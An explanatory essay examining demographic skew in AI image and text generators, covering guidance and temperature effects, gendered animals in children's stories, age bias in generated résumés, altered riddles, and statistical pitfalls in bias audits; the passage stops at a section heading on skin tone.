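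Sometimes a model replaces a requested object with one the prompt doesn't mention. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) prompted Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and SDXL for "a tea cup of iced coke". All three put the drink in a glass instead of a cup, presumably because iced coke usually comes in one. The researchers call this latent concept misalignment.

To find more cases, the researchers had GPT-3.5 suggest 499 awkward pairs and generated 20 pictures for each. They kept 173 pairs that fit this pattern and that SDXL failed to draw in all 20 attempts. Because they selected the pairs for failure, the numbers don't show how common the problem is, but they confirm that a model can repeatedly fail to draw two ordinary things together.

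Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to confusion in the model's internal representation of meaning. Their experiment doesn't isolate the text encoder, and one result suggests the encoder isn't the main problem. When they gave SDXL only the neglected item for the first part of the denoising and the full prompt afterward, it could draw more than half of the pairs. The encoder was the same, so the encoded prompt must have contained enough information to finish those pictures correctly.

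### When one person's appearance depends on the other's

Even with a clear prompt, the image generator has to apply each description to the right part of the picture. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) examines when diffusion models can do this for new combinations. In tests using computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, some but not all models could draw more objects than any training picture had contained.

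The successful models differed from the failed ones in their noise estimates. In the successful models, the estimate for one part of the picture depended mainly on nearby pixels and on the part of the prompt that applied there, a property Bradley calls locality. When Bradley forced a failed model's estimates to be local, the model began to succeed, so locality was a cause of the success.

If the prompt asks for a doctor and a child, a local model would decide the child's skin color from the description of the child. A less local model might also consider the doctor's skin or the surrounding clinic, and then draw the child who usually appears in such a picture. Nobody seems to have tested this on photographs of people, which are much more complicated than pictures of simple shapes.

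Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Steer Away from Mode Collisions*, suggest another way one part of a prompt can dominate. A photograph of a large cat with a barely visible dog in the background still fits the caption "a cat and a dog". If many training pictures are like this, a model may give high probability to images that are nearly all cat. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and it fits the doctor pictures poorly, because Midjourney drew the child in plain view but with the wrong skin color.

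Combining separate descriptions while the picture is being made doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) tested basic diffusion models that learned each part separately and combined their estimates only during sampling. These models performed poorly when the combination lay outside what they had learned. The study suggests that models like Stable Diffusion, which work on a compressed version of the picture, might do better, so its result doesn't carry over directly to most image generators.

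### What guidance does to the odds

Guidance makes a picture match its prompt more closely, so it might seem an unlikely cause of pictures that ignore the prompt. But it can also exaggerate a skew. At each step of denoising, the generator makes one noise estimate with the prompt and another with a blank prompt, then combines them:

guided estimate = blank estimate + w × (prompt estimate − blank estimate)

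The user or the developer chooses the guidance scale, w. At w = 1, the blank estimates cancel out and only the estimate for the prompt remains. The usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5.

Some algebra shows what this ought to do:

1. Apart from a scaling factor, a noise estimate gives the direction in which a picture x becomes more probable. The blank estimate corresponds to the slope of log p(x), where p(x) is the picture's probability without a prompt.
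2. The prompt estimate corresponds to the slope of log p(x|c), where c is the prompt.
3. The guided estimate therefore corresponds to the slope of log p(x) + w × [log p(x|c) − log p(x)].
4. Undoing the logarithm gives a target distribution proportional to

p(x) × [p(x|c) ÷ p(x)]^w

The ratio in brackets is above 1 for pictures that are more common with the prompt than without it. Raising it to a high power strongly favors these pictures.

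Suppose women are 45% of the people in all images and 25% of those in images of engineers. The ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.45 = 0.56 for women and 0.75 ÷ 0.55 = 1.36 for men. At w = 7.5, the relative weights are

women: 0.45 × 0.56^7.5 ≈ 0.0055

men: 0.55 × 1.36^7.5 ≈ 5.6

Women would then be about 0.1% of the engineers. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Guidance scale | Women among generated engineers |
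|---|---|
| 0 (prompt has no effect) | 45% |
| 1 (no extra guidance) | 25% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 7.5 | 0.1% |

Real generators are usually much less extreme. One reason is that the calculation treats all pictures of women as equally poor matches for "engineer". Most pictures of women don't show engineers, but one of a woman in a hard hat studying a blueprint may match the prompt as well as any picture of a man. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* that guidance preserves the target's proportions if, among the pictures for a prompt, the strength of the match is distributed in the same way for each group. In that case, women would remain 25% of engineers at any guidance scale. The two percentages at the start of the example are therefore compatible with almost any result from 0.1% to 25%.

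The other reason is that generators don't sample exactly from the target. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the formula as an idealized interpretation that applies locally, at each step. Together, the steps don't produce an exact sample from the final distribution. Kim and colleagues also distinguish the target from what the model generates.

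Kim and colleagues measured the effect by generating pictures for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. In FLUX.2, a recent open model, an occupation's highest and lowest shares of women across the five scales differed by 15.9 percentage points on average. They also compared low and high guidance for jobs held mostly by men in the United States. Among the jobs where higher guidance increased the share of men, the average increase was 18.2 points in FLUX.2 and 8.4 points in Stable Diffusion 3.

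In FLUX.2, guidance exaggerated the majority gender for 96.2% of the prompts about mostly male jobs but only 39.6% of those about mostly female jobs. Kim and colleagues think this is because the blank prompt leans toward women, so subtracting its estimate pushes the picture toward men. When they shifted the blank prompt toward men, the difference in the size of the effect shrank from 8.2 points to 4.7, which supports their explanation.

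The effect also depends on the prompt. Rahman and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew lawyers as strongly masculine and librarians as strongly feminine at a wide range of guidance scales, while lead scientists stayed close to the middle. The scientist prompt included goggles, though, so some of those faces may have been hard to classify.

Seshadri and colleagues' work on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is further evidence against the extreme 0.1% figure. At the default guidance setting, the model exaggerated the gender skew by only about two points once the prompts resembled the training captions and left out gender. The 0.1% figure is best read as an illustration of how strong the effect could be.

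All these measurements concern open prompts. When the prompt specifies a Black doctor and a white child, guidance should help, provided that the model can tell the requested scene from the usual one. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the formula measures how well a picture matches the prompt, so the odds of getting the requested scene are

odds = (how common it is compared with the usual scene) × (how much better it matches the prompt)^w

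In another invented example, the usual scene is 1,000 times as common as the requested one. If the requested scene matches the encoded prompt three times as well, then at w = 7.5 the odds in its favor are 3^7.5 ÷ 1,000, or about 3.8 to 1, and the request succeeds 79% of the time. If it matches twice as well, the request succeeds 15% of the time. If both scenes match equally well, perhaps because the model doesn't register who is supposed to be white, the request succeeds 0.1% of the time at any guidance scale.

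Guidance can make a very rare scene appear, but only if the rest of the system gets the roles mostly right. If the formula is roughly correct, a prompt that fails hundreds of times suggests that the model barely distinguishes the two scenes, or that it treats the usual one as the better match for the prompt. Guidance is therefore a more plausible cause of skewed defaults than of failures like Midjourney's.

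### The doctor and the child

Nobody has traced Midjourney's failure to its cause. Midjourney's training data and code are closed, so outsiders can't count the roles in its captions, inspect its encoded prompts or retrain it. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that their method doesn't work on closed commercial models, and Zhao and colleagues left Midjourney out of their main experiments for the same reason. The pictures still offer some evidence, because the possible causes would produce different mistakes.

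When asked for Black doctors with white children, Midjourney made both the doctor and the child Black in nearly every picture. If it had replaced the request with the more familiar scene of white doctors with Black children, most of the doctors would have been white, but Alenichev estimated that only about 6% were. If it had mixed up the two descriptions at random, it should have got the doctor wrong about as often as the child.

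This case looks more like the glass of iced coke. "Black African doctor" may have led the model to draw an African clinic. Children in photographs of such clinics are usually Black, and that association may have influenced the image more than the word "white" did. This would also explain why Axbom's blonde child became Black when he added "in Africa", and why Adobe Firefly succeeded with a prompt that didn't mention Africa.

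An African setting can't explain why Meta's generator turned an Asian man and his white wife into an Asian couple. Both failures could come from a learned tendency to make people in the same picture look alike, or from an advantage for whichever group comes first in the prompt, like the one in Stable Diffusion. In each case, the group that went missing came second. The Midjourney prompts mentioned the Black doctor before the white child, and Sato's mentioned the Asian man before the white woman. WIRED asked Sora for "one Black partner and one white partner" and often got two Black people. Repeating the prompts with the order reversed would be an easy way to test the second explanation.

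Role coverage probably matters less for this failure, unless Midjourney's training data had very few white children in the care of any doctor. Guidance may have made the usual scene more dominant, but it is unlikely to have been the original cause. These judgments rest on a few hundred pictures, and several causes could have worked together.

Using a language model to process the prompt may help, though the evidence is limited. In Zhao and colleagues' test, DALL-E 3 drew many of the pairs that SDXL never drew correctly, which they credit to its more detailed training captions. Anole, a model that generates text and images piece by piece in a single system, did little better than SDXL, so this design doesn't solve the problem by itself. Both models are now old, and there are no published tests on newer ones.

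Generated images can show unusual roles when no stereotype interferes. *ROLECUE* (2026), a test of whether AI models can understand pictures, uses 192 generated images in which a person in a red shirt and a person in a blue shirt perform actions such as bandaging, feeding and carrying, with each color in each role. People checked that every image showed the right person doing the action, but this doesn't show how often a generator would get such a request right on the first attempt. The task is also easier than Alenichev's, because people in red shirts are no more likely to bandage people in blue shirts than the reverse.

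## How does the same skew appear in generated text?

A language model doesn't have to lay out a scene, so it avoids some of the trouble that image generators have with two people in one picture. Its defaults are still skewed, and the skew can appear in a single pronoun that gives a character a gender the prompt left open. But the model can also leave the gender out.

### Temperature and the choice of a pronoun

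Suppose a story has reached "The surgeon washed" and only two words can follow, "his" with a probability of 0.7 and "her" with a probability of 0.3. If the software picks at random in those proportions, 70% of the stories will have a male surgeon. Temperature changes the proportions before the pick. The software raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

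P(his) = 0.7^(1/T) ÷ (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the result is 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Other settings give:

| Temperature | Stories with "his" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 66% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0 (always the likeliest word) | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, sampling adds nothing to the skew already in the model. Below 1 it exaggerates the skew, much as guidance can in image models. At 0 every surgeon is a man, and would be even if the model gave "his" a probability of only 51% and "her" 49%. Someone who gets ten male surgeons in a row at a low temperature therefore can't tell a slight skew from a strong one. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of the two pronouns more equal, but it also makes unlikely words more common throughout the rest of the story, so the writing eventually becomes incoherent.

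### How later training changes the odds

The probabilities come first from pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant. Often, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Further training makes the original model more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also write policies, such as a rule against assuming a person's gender, and have people or another model score how well answers follow them.

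A standard idealized version of this training rewards high scores but penalizes moving far from the pretrained model. The result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

where β sets how firmly the training holds the model to its starting point. In effect, training multiplies the probability of each wording by some factor and then rescales. In this invented example, the factor is 6:

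| Wording | After pretraining | If training favors "her" | If training favors wording without gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| "his" | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| "her" | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| No gender | 20% | 10% | 60% |

Favoring "her" reverses the default. Favoring neutral wording makes both pronouns rarer but still leaves three male surgeons for every female one, so a reader who notices only the characters whose gender is stated would see the same skew.

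In real training, a preference learned from one kind of story spreads to others in ways that are hard to predict. A developer who corrects the skew in stories about surgeons may also have no training examples about bears.

### Talking animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) tested six language models on children's stories. They gave each model an opening in which an animal says that it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three sentences about what happened when it arrived. They used seven animals (including bears), four places and, for most models, three temperatures, and ran each combination 50 times, for 23,800 stories in total. They then used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal. Its results closely matched the researchers' own labels on 200 stories, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.95.

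Only 513 stories, or 2.2%, had a female animal. In 57.2%, the model called the animal "it" or simply repeated its name. The table also shows how about 1,300 people completed nearly the same story in an earlier survey:

| Writer | Female | Male | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
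| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

GPT-5.1 gave many more of its animals a gender than the older GPT-4o did, and that gender was nearly always male. Mistral's model produced nine female characters, all cats, in 4,200 stories.

Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to produce a female animal, but they compare the models' stories about all four places with survey responses about only a river. For the river alone, 2.8% of the models' animals were female, so the gap is closer to fivefold. The respondents were volunteers who mostly found the survey through The Pudding, a data journalism site, and they may not write like people in general.

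Published books are another possible baseline. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) summarizes Walsh's earlier analysis of 300 popular children's books. Most of the 13 most common animals were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male over 90% of the time. Cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. The language models, by contrast, left 96% of birds and 82% of cats without a gender, so these animals were rarely female in the generated stories. A fair comparison would need longer stories, though, because a three-sentence story can avoid pronouns more naturally than a whole picture book can.

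Walsh argues that AI companies have nearly erased female animals by using neutral wording to avoid gender bias. This plausibly explains part of the pattern. The six models differ greatly, and even the two from OpenAI differ from each other, which suggests that choices made after pretraining matter, although Finkley and colleagues can't rule out differences in pretraining data.

However, much of the neutrality needs no special explanation, since English speakers often call an animal "it" and the people in the survey avoided gender in almost half their stories. A general rule against assuming gender would also fit GPT-5.1's results poorly, because the model left 99.3% of birds without a gender but made dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice male more than 77% of the time.

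Dogs are the clearest problem for Walsh's explanation. In the river stories, the models used gender-neutral wording for dogs less often than people did (35.9% against 43.3%). Yet only 19 of the models' 3,400 dogs across all settings were female (0.6%), compared with 12.7% in the survey. Neutral wording can't explain the shortage of female dogs if the models used it less than people did.

Sampling temperature alone can't explain why the models made so many more dogs male than female. People in the survey made dogs male rather than female by about 3.5 to 1, and the models did so by about 119 to 1. Sampling would turn the first ratio into the second only at a temperature of about 0.26, and the lowest setting in the study was 0.5. The training texts may contain an even smaller share of female dogs than the survey did, or post-training may have concentrated the probabilities on one answer. OLMo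 3's developers have released versions from before and after post-training, so running the same prompts on both would help separate these explanations.

Changing the temperature made little difference in the study, which isn't surprising because most of the models ran at settings between 0.75 and 1.25. In that range, a word's 70% chance of being chosen would vary only between 66% and 76%, and a preference of 119 to 1 would barely change.

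### Women at work

Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected companies to have overlooked them. Researchers and the press have given far more attention to stories about doctors or flight attendants, so developers have had more reason to adjust those.

Some results for stories about people show the opposite skew. Finkley and colleagues describe a study by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women in fields stereotyped as female, as other studies would predict, but also in some fields stereotyped as male. Efforts to reduce bias may explain this reversal, which resembles the invented example in which training favors "her" and DALL-E 3's tendency to draw lone professionals as women.

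A model can therefore produce too many women in one kind of story and too few in another. If developers corrected the skew with training examples about occupations, the correction might not carry over to a story about a talking dog. This is only a guess, because neither study compared a model before and after such training. Even so, a test based on obvious examples like doctors and engineers may make a model's other defaults look better than they are.

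Mickel and colleagues, cited by Finkley and colleagues, found that increasing the number of women in a model's output didn't remove differences in how it described women and men. Lucy and Bamman had earlier found that stories by GPT-3, a much older model, mainly described female characters by their appearance and associated male characters with power.

*He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) reports a similar contrast in current chatbots, based on 112 story prompts submitted to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Men in the stories had plans, ambitions and futures, while women had emotions, relationships and caregiving roles. The stories also contained familiar racial narratives.

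This is an opinion article with a small sample of about 28 prompts per chatbot, if the researchers divided them evenly. Deciding whether a character has an ambition or an emotion also takes more judgment than counting pronouns, because many characters have both. The article is best treated as a reason to run a larger test in which the people labeling the stories don't know the character's gender. Researchers could give the same character a man's name in half the stories and a woman's name in the other half, then hide the names and pronouns from the labelers.

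### Age in ChatGPT's résumés

A large study of résumés used names in a similar way. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined whether the internet and the models trained on it make women seem younger than they are. Age is useful to study because it has a fairly clear baseline. US census data since 2009 show no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce.

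The researchers found that women looked younger than men across more than 1.3 million online images and thousands of videos. Some of this gap could come from makeup, or from the people and software estimating the ages. For celebrities, though, the researchers could calculate ages from birth dates and dated photographs. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in images from IMDb, a film and television database, and 3.3 years younger in images from Wikipedia. Celebrities are unusual, since film studios may prefer to cast young women, but photographs of them are a large part of what image models can learn from.

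The same association appears in text. For 3,495 words for kinds of people, the researchers measured how closely GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, associated each word with men rather than women and with age rather than youth. Words more closely associated with men also tended to be more closely associated with age, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers found similar patterns in eight other language models.

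To see how this affects generated text, the researchers asked ChatGPT for résumés in 54 occupations in June 2024, using GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. They chose 16 women's names and 16 men's names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and implied age, and requested 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in all.

The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. The researchers also requested 2,700 résumés without specifying a name or gender, and the people in those were older than the women and younger than the men. The effect didn't depend on the chosen names, because when ChatGPT picked the name and gender itself, the men were still 1.3 years older than the women in the same occupation.

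The main test had equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, so counting them would have found no skew. The skew was in age, which the prompt left open. The researchers measured how the distribution of ages for an engineer changed when the name was a woman's, rather than P(woman | "engineer").

ChatGPT then scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. Young women scored better than young men, but older men received the highest scores. The extra benefit of age for men was about 0.04 points per year, or 1.6 points over 40 years. This is small, but it could affect a ranking if many applicants have nearly the same score.

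The experiment is strong evidence that the name caused the difference, since the researchers changed nothing else in the request. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT learned the difference from online photographs or text. The online skew is in the same direction, but Guilbeault and colleagues couldn't retrain ChatGPT on other data, and they don't identify the mechanism.

### The surgeon who is the father

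Language models can also override what a prompt states outright. The best-known example is a riddle that people once used to expose sexism. In the riddle, a man and his son are in a car crash, and the man dies. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." How is this possible? The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper about whether language models have minds, reports that models reliably answer that the surgeon is the mother. They have also given this answer to versions of the riddle where it makes no sense, such as one where the mother died or one that stresses that the surgeon is male.

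In a conversation shared from Le Chat, Mistral AI's chatbot, the user asked about an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy’s father". Although the answer was already in the question, the chatbot replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother and that the riddle highlights gender biases.

One shared conversation shows that this can happen but not how often. People are more likely to post a funny failure than a correct answer, and a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asked eight models 100 short commonsense questions, repeating each one. On average, the share of questions a model got right every time was about 10 percentage points lower than its overall accuracy.

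Models probably fail because the original riddle is so common online. In the text they learn from, the words "surgeon", "can't operate" and "my son" are nearly always followed by "mother", and an altered version keeps most of those words.

### Tests on other altered riddles

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more systematically. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday. The surgeon riddle isn't in the set.

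They gave both versions of each riddle to nine models ten times each, without extended reasoning. They also tested 100 adults, who each saw six riddles. To check which riddles the models had memorized, they gave each model the first 40% of every original and asked it to continue word for word.

| Solver | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals completed nearly word for word |
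|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

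The models did better on the original riddles, and people did better on the altered ones. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to the altered riddles. The better a model had memorized an original riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

A model that has memorized a riddle can still solve an altered version, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same number of riddles nearly word for word, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions and Claude about 35%. Newer models don't always do better, since GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1.

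Some of the models' answers may be more reasonable than they look. If a user changes one word of a famous riddle, the change could reasonably be a typo, and the user may want the traditional answer. Fascendini and colleagues raise the related objection that it is sensible to expect a trick when nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains one. But a typo can't explain a prompt that calls the surgeon "emphatically male."

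Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same problem when they tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the altered ones. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models tested date from October 2024 to May 2025.

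Extended reasoning may also help models avoid hidden assumptions about people. One category in Tang's benchmark covers questions that invite a default assumption, such as that a surgeon is male. The eight models averaged 51.7% on it, and extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 20 points. But the category has only five questions, so 20 points equals one question. In some other categories, extended reasoning lowered the scores.

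Developers have also tried to fix this directly. In its published instructions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Anthropic told the model to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before answering, in case the user had changed one.

None of these results gives a current failure rate for the surgeon riddle. Newer models have since replaced the latest ones tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers may have trained later models on this riddle because it became famous. A fair test would include less famous versions with other professions and relatives, and would repeat each one many times.

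### The riddle and the picture

In the riddle, as in Alenichev's pictures of doctors, a frequent pattern overrides a plain statement. Midjourney drew Black children when the prompt said "white children", and Le Chat answered "mother" when the riddle said "father". But Le Chat's error goes against the stereotype that surgeons are men. A simple preference for male surgeons should make the altered riddle easy, because it says that the surgeon is a man. The riddle is difficult because the surgeon in the famous version is a woman. A model can therefore ignore an explicit description and give a less stereotypical answer, if that answer is familiar enough.

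The evidence for this kind of replacement is better for riddles than for images, where Lovering and Pavlick's caption counts gave it only mixed support. Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model had memorized each riddle, and found that stronger memorization was associated with more errors on the altered version. This is still a correlation, but memorization is a more direct measure of the proposed cause than caption counts are.

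The two failures also differ in how easily a user can get around them. A language model has the exact words of the prompt available throughout its answer, so it can quote them, compare them with the familiar version of the riddle and correct itself. An image generator works from an encoded prompt that may no longer specify clearly who is supposed to be white. The riddle also requires an explanation, whereas Alenichev asked for a scene. A model that calls the father a mother in a riddle might easily write a story about a male surgeon and his son, because that request doesn't resemble a puzzle with a known answer.

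Both kinds of failure could also affect the same request. If a prompt rewriter replaced an unusual description with a familiar one, the image generator could follow the rewritten prompt exactly and still draw the wrong person.

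## How is demographic skew measured, and where do the measurements mislead?

Two measurements of the same model can differ widely. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers safety tests of a newer image generator, DALL-E 3 drew men 86% of the time for open prompts about one person. But in Wan and Chang's 120 single portraits from DALL-E 3, about 70% of the people were women (about 30% men). With so few portraits, chance could easily move their figure by eight points, but it could not explain the gap of about 56 points.

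Both teams chose prompts, generated images, labeled the people in them, summarized the labels and compared the results, but they used different prompts. OpenAI also sent its prompts through a chat model and labeled the images automatically, whereas Wan and Chang relied mainly on human labelers. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, and the published details don't show which did.

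### Choosing the prompts

Small changes in wording can matter more than anything else in an audit. Seshadri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for attorneys in four ways, none of which mentioned gender, and generated 500 images for each:

| Prompt | Women |
|---|---|
| "A portrait photo of an attorney" | 9.4% |
| "A photo of the face of an attorney" | 42.8% |
| "A photo of an attorney smiling" | 43.1% |
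| "A photo of an attorney at work" | 65.1% |

With 500 images, chance accounts for only about four percentage points in either direction. Someone who tested only the portrait prompt would conclude that the model generates attorneys as men, but would conclude from the "at work" prompt alone that it generates them more often as women.

The prompt also affected how much the model seemed to exaggerate the skew in its training data. Averaged over all the occupations, the exaggeration was 10.2 points for the "face" prompt and 17.6 for the portrait prompt.

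Generating more images from the same few prompts reveals little about a model's general default. Balestri's audit found that GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 70.6% of 1,600 images, with a margin of error of about two points for the four prompts it used. But the share of men ranged from 27.5% to 99.2% across those prompts. If the four are treated as a sample of all the neutral ways to ask for a person, the margin is roughly 50 points. An auditor generating 1,600 images would learn more about the model's general default from 80 prompts with 20 images each.

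Using the same prompt for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Balestri's results for "someone" suggest that OpenAI's and Google's models both draw mostly women, but the results for "a human being" suggest that they have opposite gender defaults.

### How many images are enough?

For a single prompt, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of women and n is the number of images. If the true share is 50%, the margin is about 22 points with 20 images, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400.

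Wan and Chang generated a single portrait for each of 40 occupations, and did this three times. The stereotype scores, where 0 means that as many people defy the stereotype as match it, were 20, −5 and 15. These vary so much that their average of 10 is hard to distinguish from 0. The score of 47.4 for pairs is much more reliable because it comes from 800 images. The single-portrait results for individual occupations are even weaker than the average, because each comes from only three pictures. For example, all three physicians were women, but that would happen one time in eight if the model drew men and women equally often.

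### What "never" means

Zero successes don't show that the true success rate is zero. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a success rate could be when every try has failed. After 300 failures in a row, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a model with that rate would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 images without a success.

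One success changes the range only a little. One success in 350 pictures is compatible with a true rate between about 0.01% and 1.6%. For Alenichev's pictures of traditional healers, with one success in 152, the range is about 0.02% to 3.6%.

With very few images, "never" means almost nothing. Qwen-Image drew a man every time Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover", but their benchmark used three images per prompt. If this result rests on only three, the true success rate could be as high as 63%. (The rule of three is inaccurate for such small numbers, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

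These calculations assume that every image is an independent draw from the same model with the same prompt, but the researchers in Alenichev's test changed the wording as they went along. If they had generated ten images for each of 30 prompts and all had failed, the 1% limit would apply to the average success rate across those prompts. For any one prompt, ten failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. The limit also wouldn't apply to a prompt that nobody tried, such as the one containing "blonde European child" that worked in Adobe Firefly.

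If a researcher rewrites a prompt after each failure and stops after a success, the success rate depends on when they stopped. It is better to use these exploratory images only to choose a prompt, leave them out of the count, and then run the chosen prompt a fixed number of times.

### Labeling gender

After generating images, an auditor has to classify the people in them. Seshadri and colleagues kept only images with a single face whose gender their software could predict with at least 90% probability. This removes many doubtful labels, but the discarded images may differ from the rest. Suppose an auditor generates 500 images, discards 100 and finds 200 women among the other 400. The reported share of women is 50%, but the share in all 500 could be from 40% to 60%.

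The software can also reproduce the stereotypes it is supposed to measure. Among their classifier's mistakes, Girrbach and colleagues found cases where it had inferred a mostly hidden person's gender from context, particularly clothing. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to label pictures from Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder, so the labels and the pictures could share the same biases. They checked the labels against human ones, and CLIP was over 95% accurate on a separate collection of real faces, so shared bias probably isn't a serious problem for clear portraits.

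An automated labeler that is accurate on portraits can be inaccurate on pictures of two people. Wan and Chang used BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, to label their images. They asked it, for example, about the gender of the person on the left. Its agreement with human labelers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90 for single portraits and 0.06 for pairs. FairFace, a classifier that finds each face and labels it separately, scored 0.83 and 0.89.

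A kappa of 0.06 is close to what guessing would produce. If half the people were women, BLIP would have agreed with the human labelers about 53% of the time. Assuming it made mistakes equally often in both directions, its labels would have reduced the stereotype score for pairs from 47 to about 3, and DALL-E 3 would have seemed almost free of stereotypes. BLIP dates from 2022 and newer models are probably more accurate, but an auditor still needs to test the labeling software on the kind of image it will label.

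Audits that use only two gender labels leave out non-binary people. Girrbach and colleagues add the labels "mixed" (several people of different genders) and "unclear", but still don't count non-binary people. An androgynous person would be labelled a man, a woman or "unclear", or be left out of the data. If a developer changed a model to draw more androgynous people, a two-gender audit might not detect any change.

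Adding a "non-binary" label wouldn't fix this, because non-binary people don't share a particular appearance. A labeler who picked them out by sight would be applying another stereotype. For pictures of invented people, an auditor can measure only how masculine or feminine they look to others.

### Agreement on race

Race is harder to label consistently. The formula for Cohen's kappa shows why raw agreement can be misleading:

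kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each label 90 of 100 faces as white and 10 as Black would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44. If each had labeled half the faces as white, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. High raw agreement is therefore weak evidence of good labeling when nearly everyone in the sample gets the same label.

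The two people who labeled images for Girrbach and colleagues agreed on race and ethnicity with a kappa of 0.654. If the seven groups and "unclear" were about equally common in the sample, the labelers would have agreed on roughly 70% of the images.

The researchers used the classifier's own labels to choose a balanced sample, and they believe this is why their labelers agreed more than those in other studies. Agreement on ordinary web pictures might therefore be lower. Besides the confusion between White, Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces, the labelers often disagreed about who was East Asian and who was Southeast Asian. They also had some trouble telling Middle Eastern faces from South Asian ones, and Black faces from Hispanic ones.

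Mistakes like these matter most for small groups. Suppose 2% of the people in a set of images look Middle Eastern, and a classifier recognizes 80% of them but also gives that label to 3% of everyone else:

measured share = (2% × 0.80) + (98% × 0.03) ≈ 4.5%

The measured share is more than twice the true share, and about two-thirds of the people given the label are mislabeled. In Balestri's audit, the software labeled 23 of Gemini's 1,600 people as Middle Eastern. A false-alarm rate of 1.5% would be enough to produce all 23 labels.

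### Measuring skin tone instead

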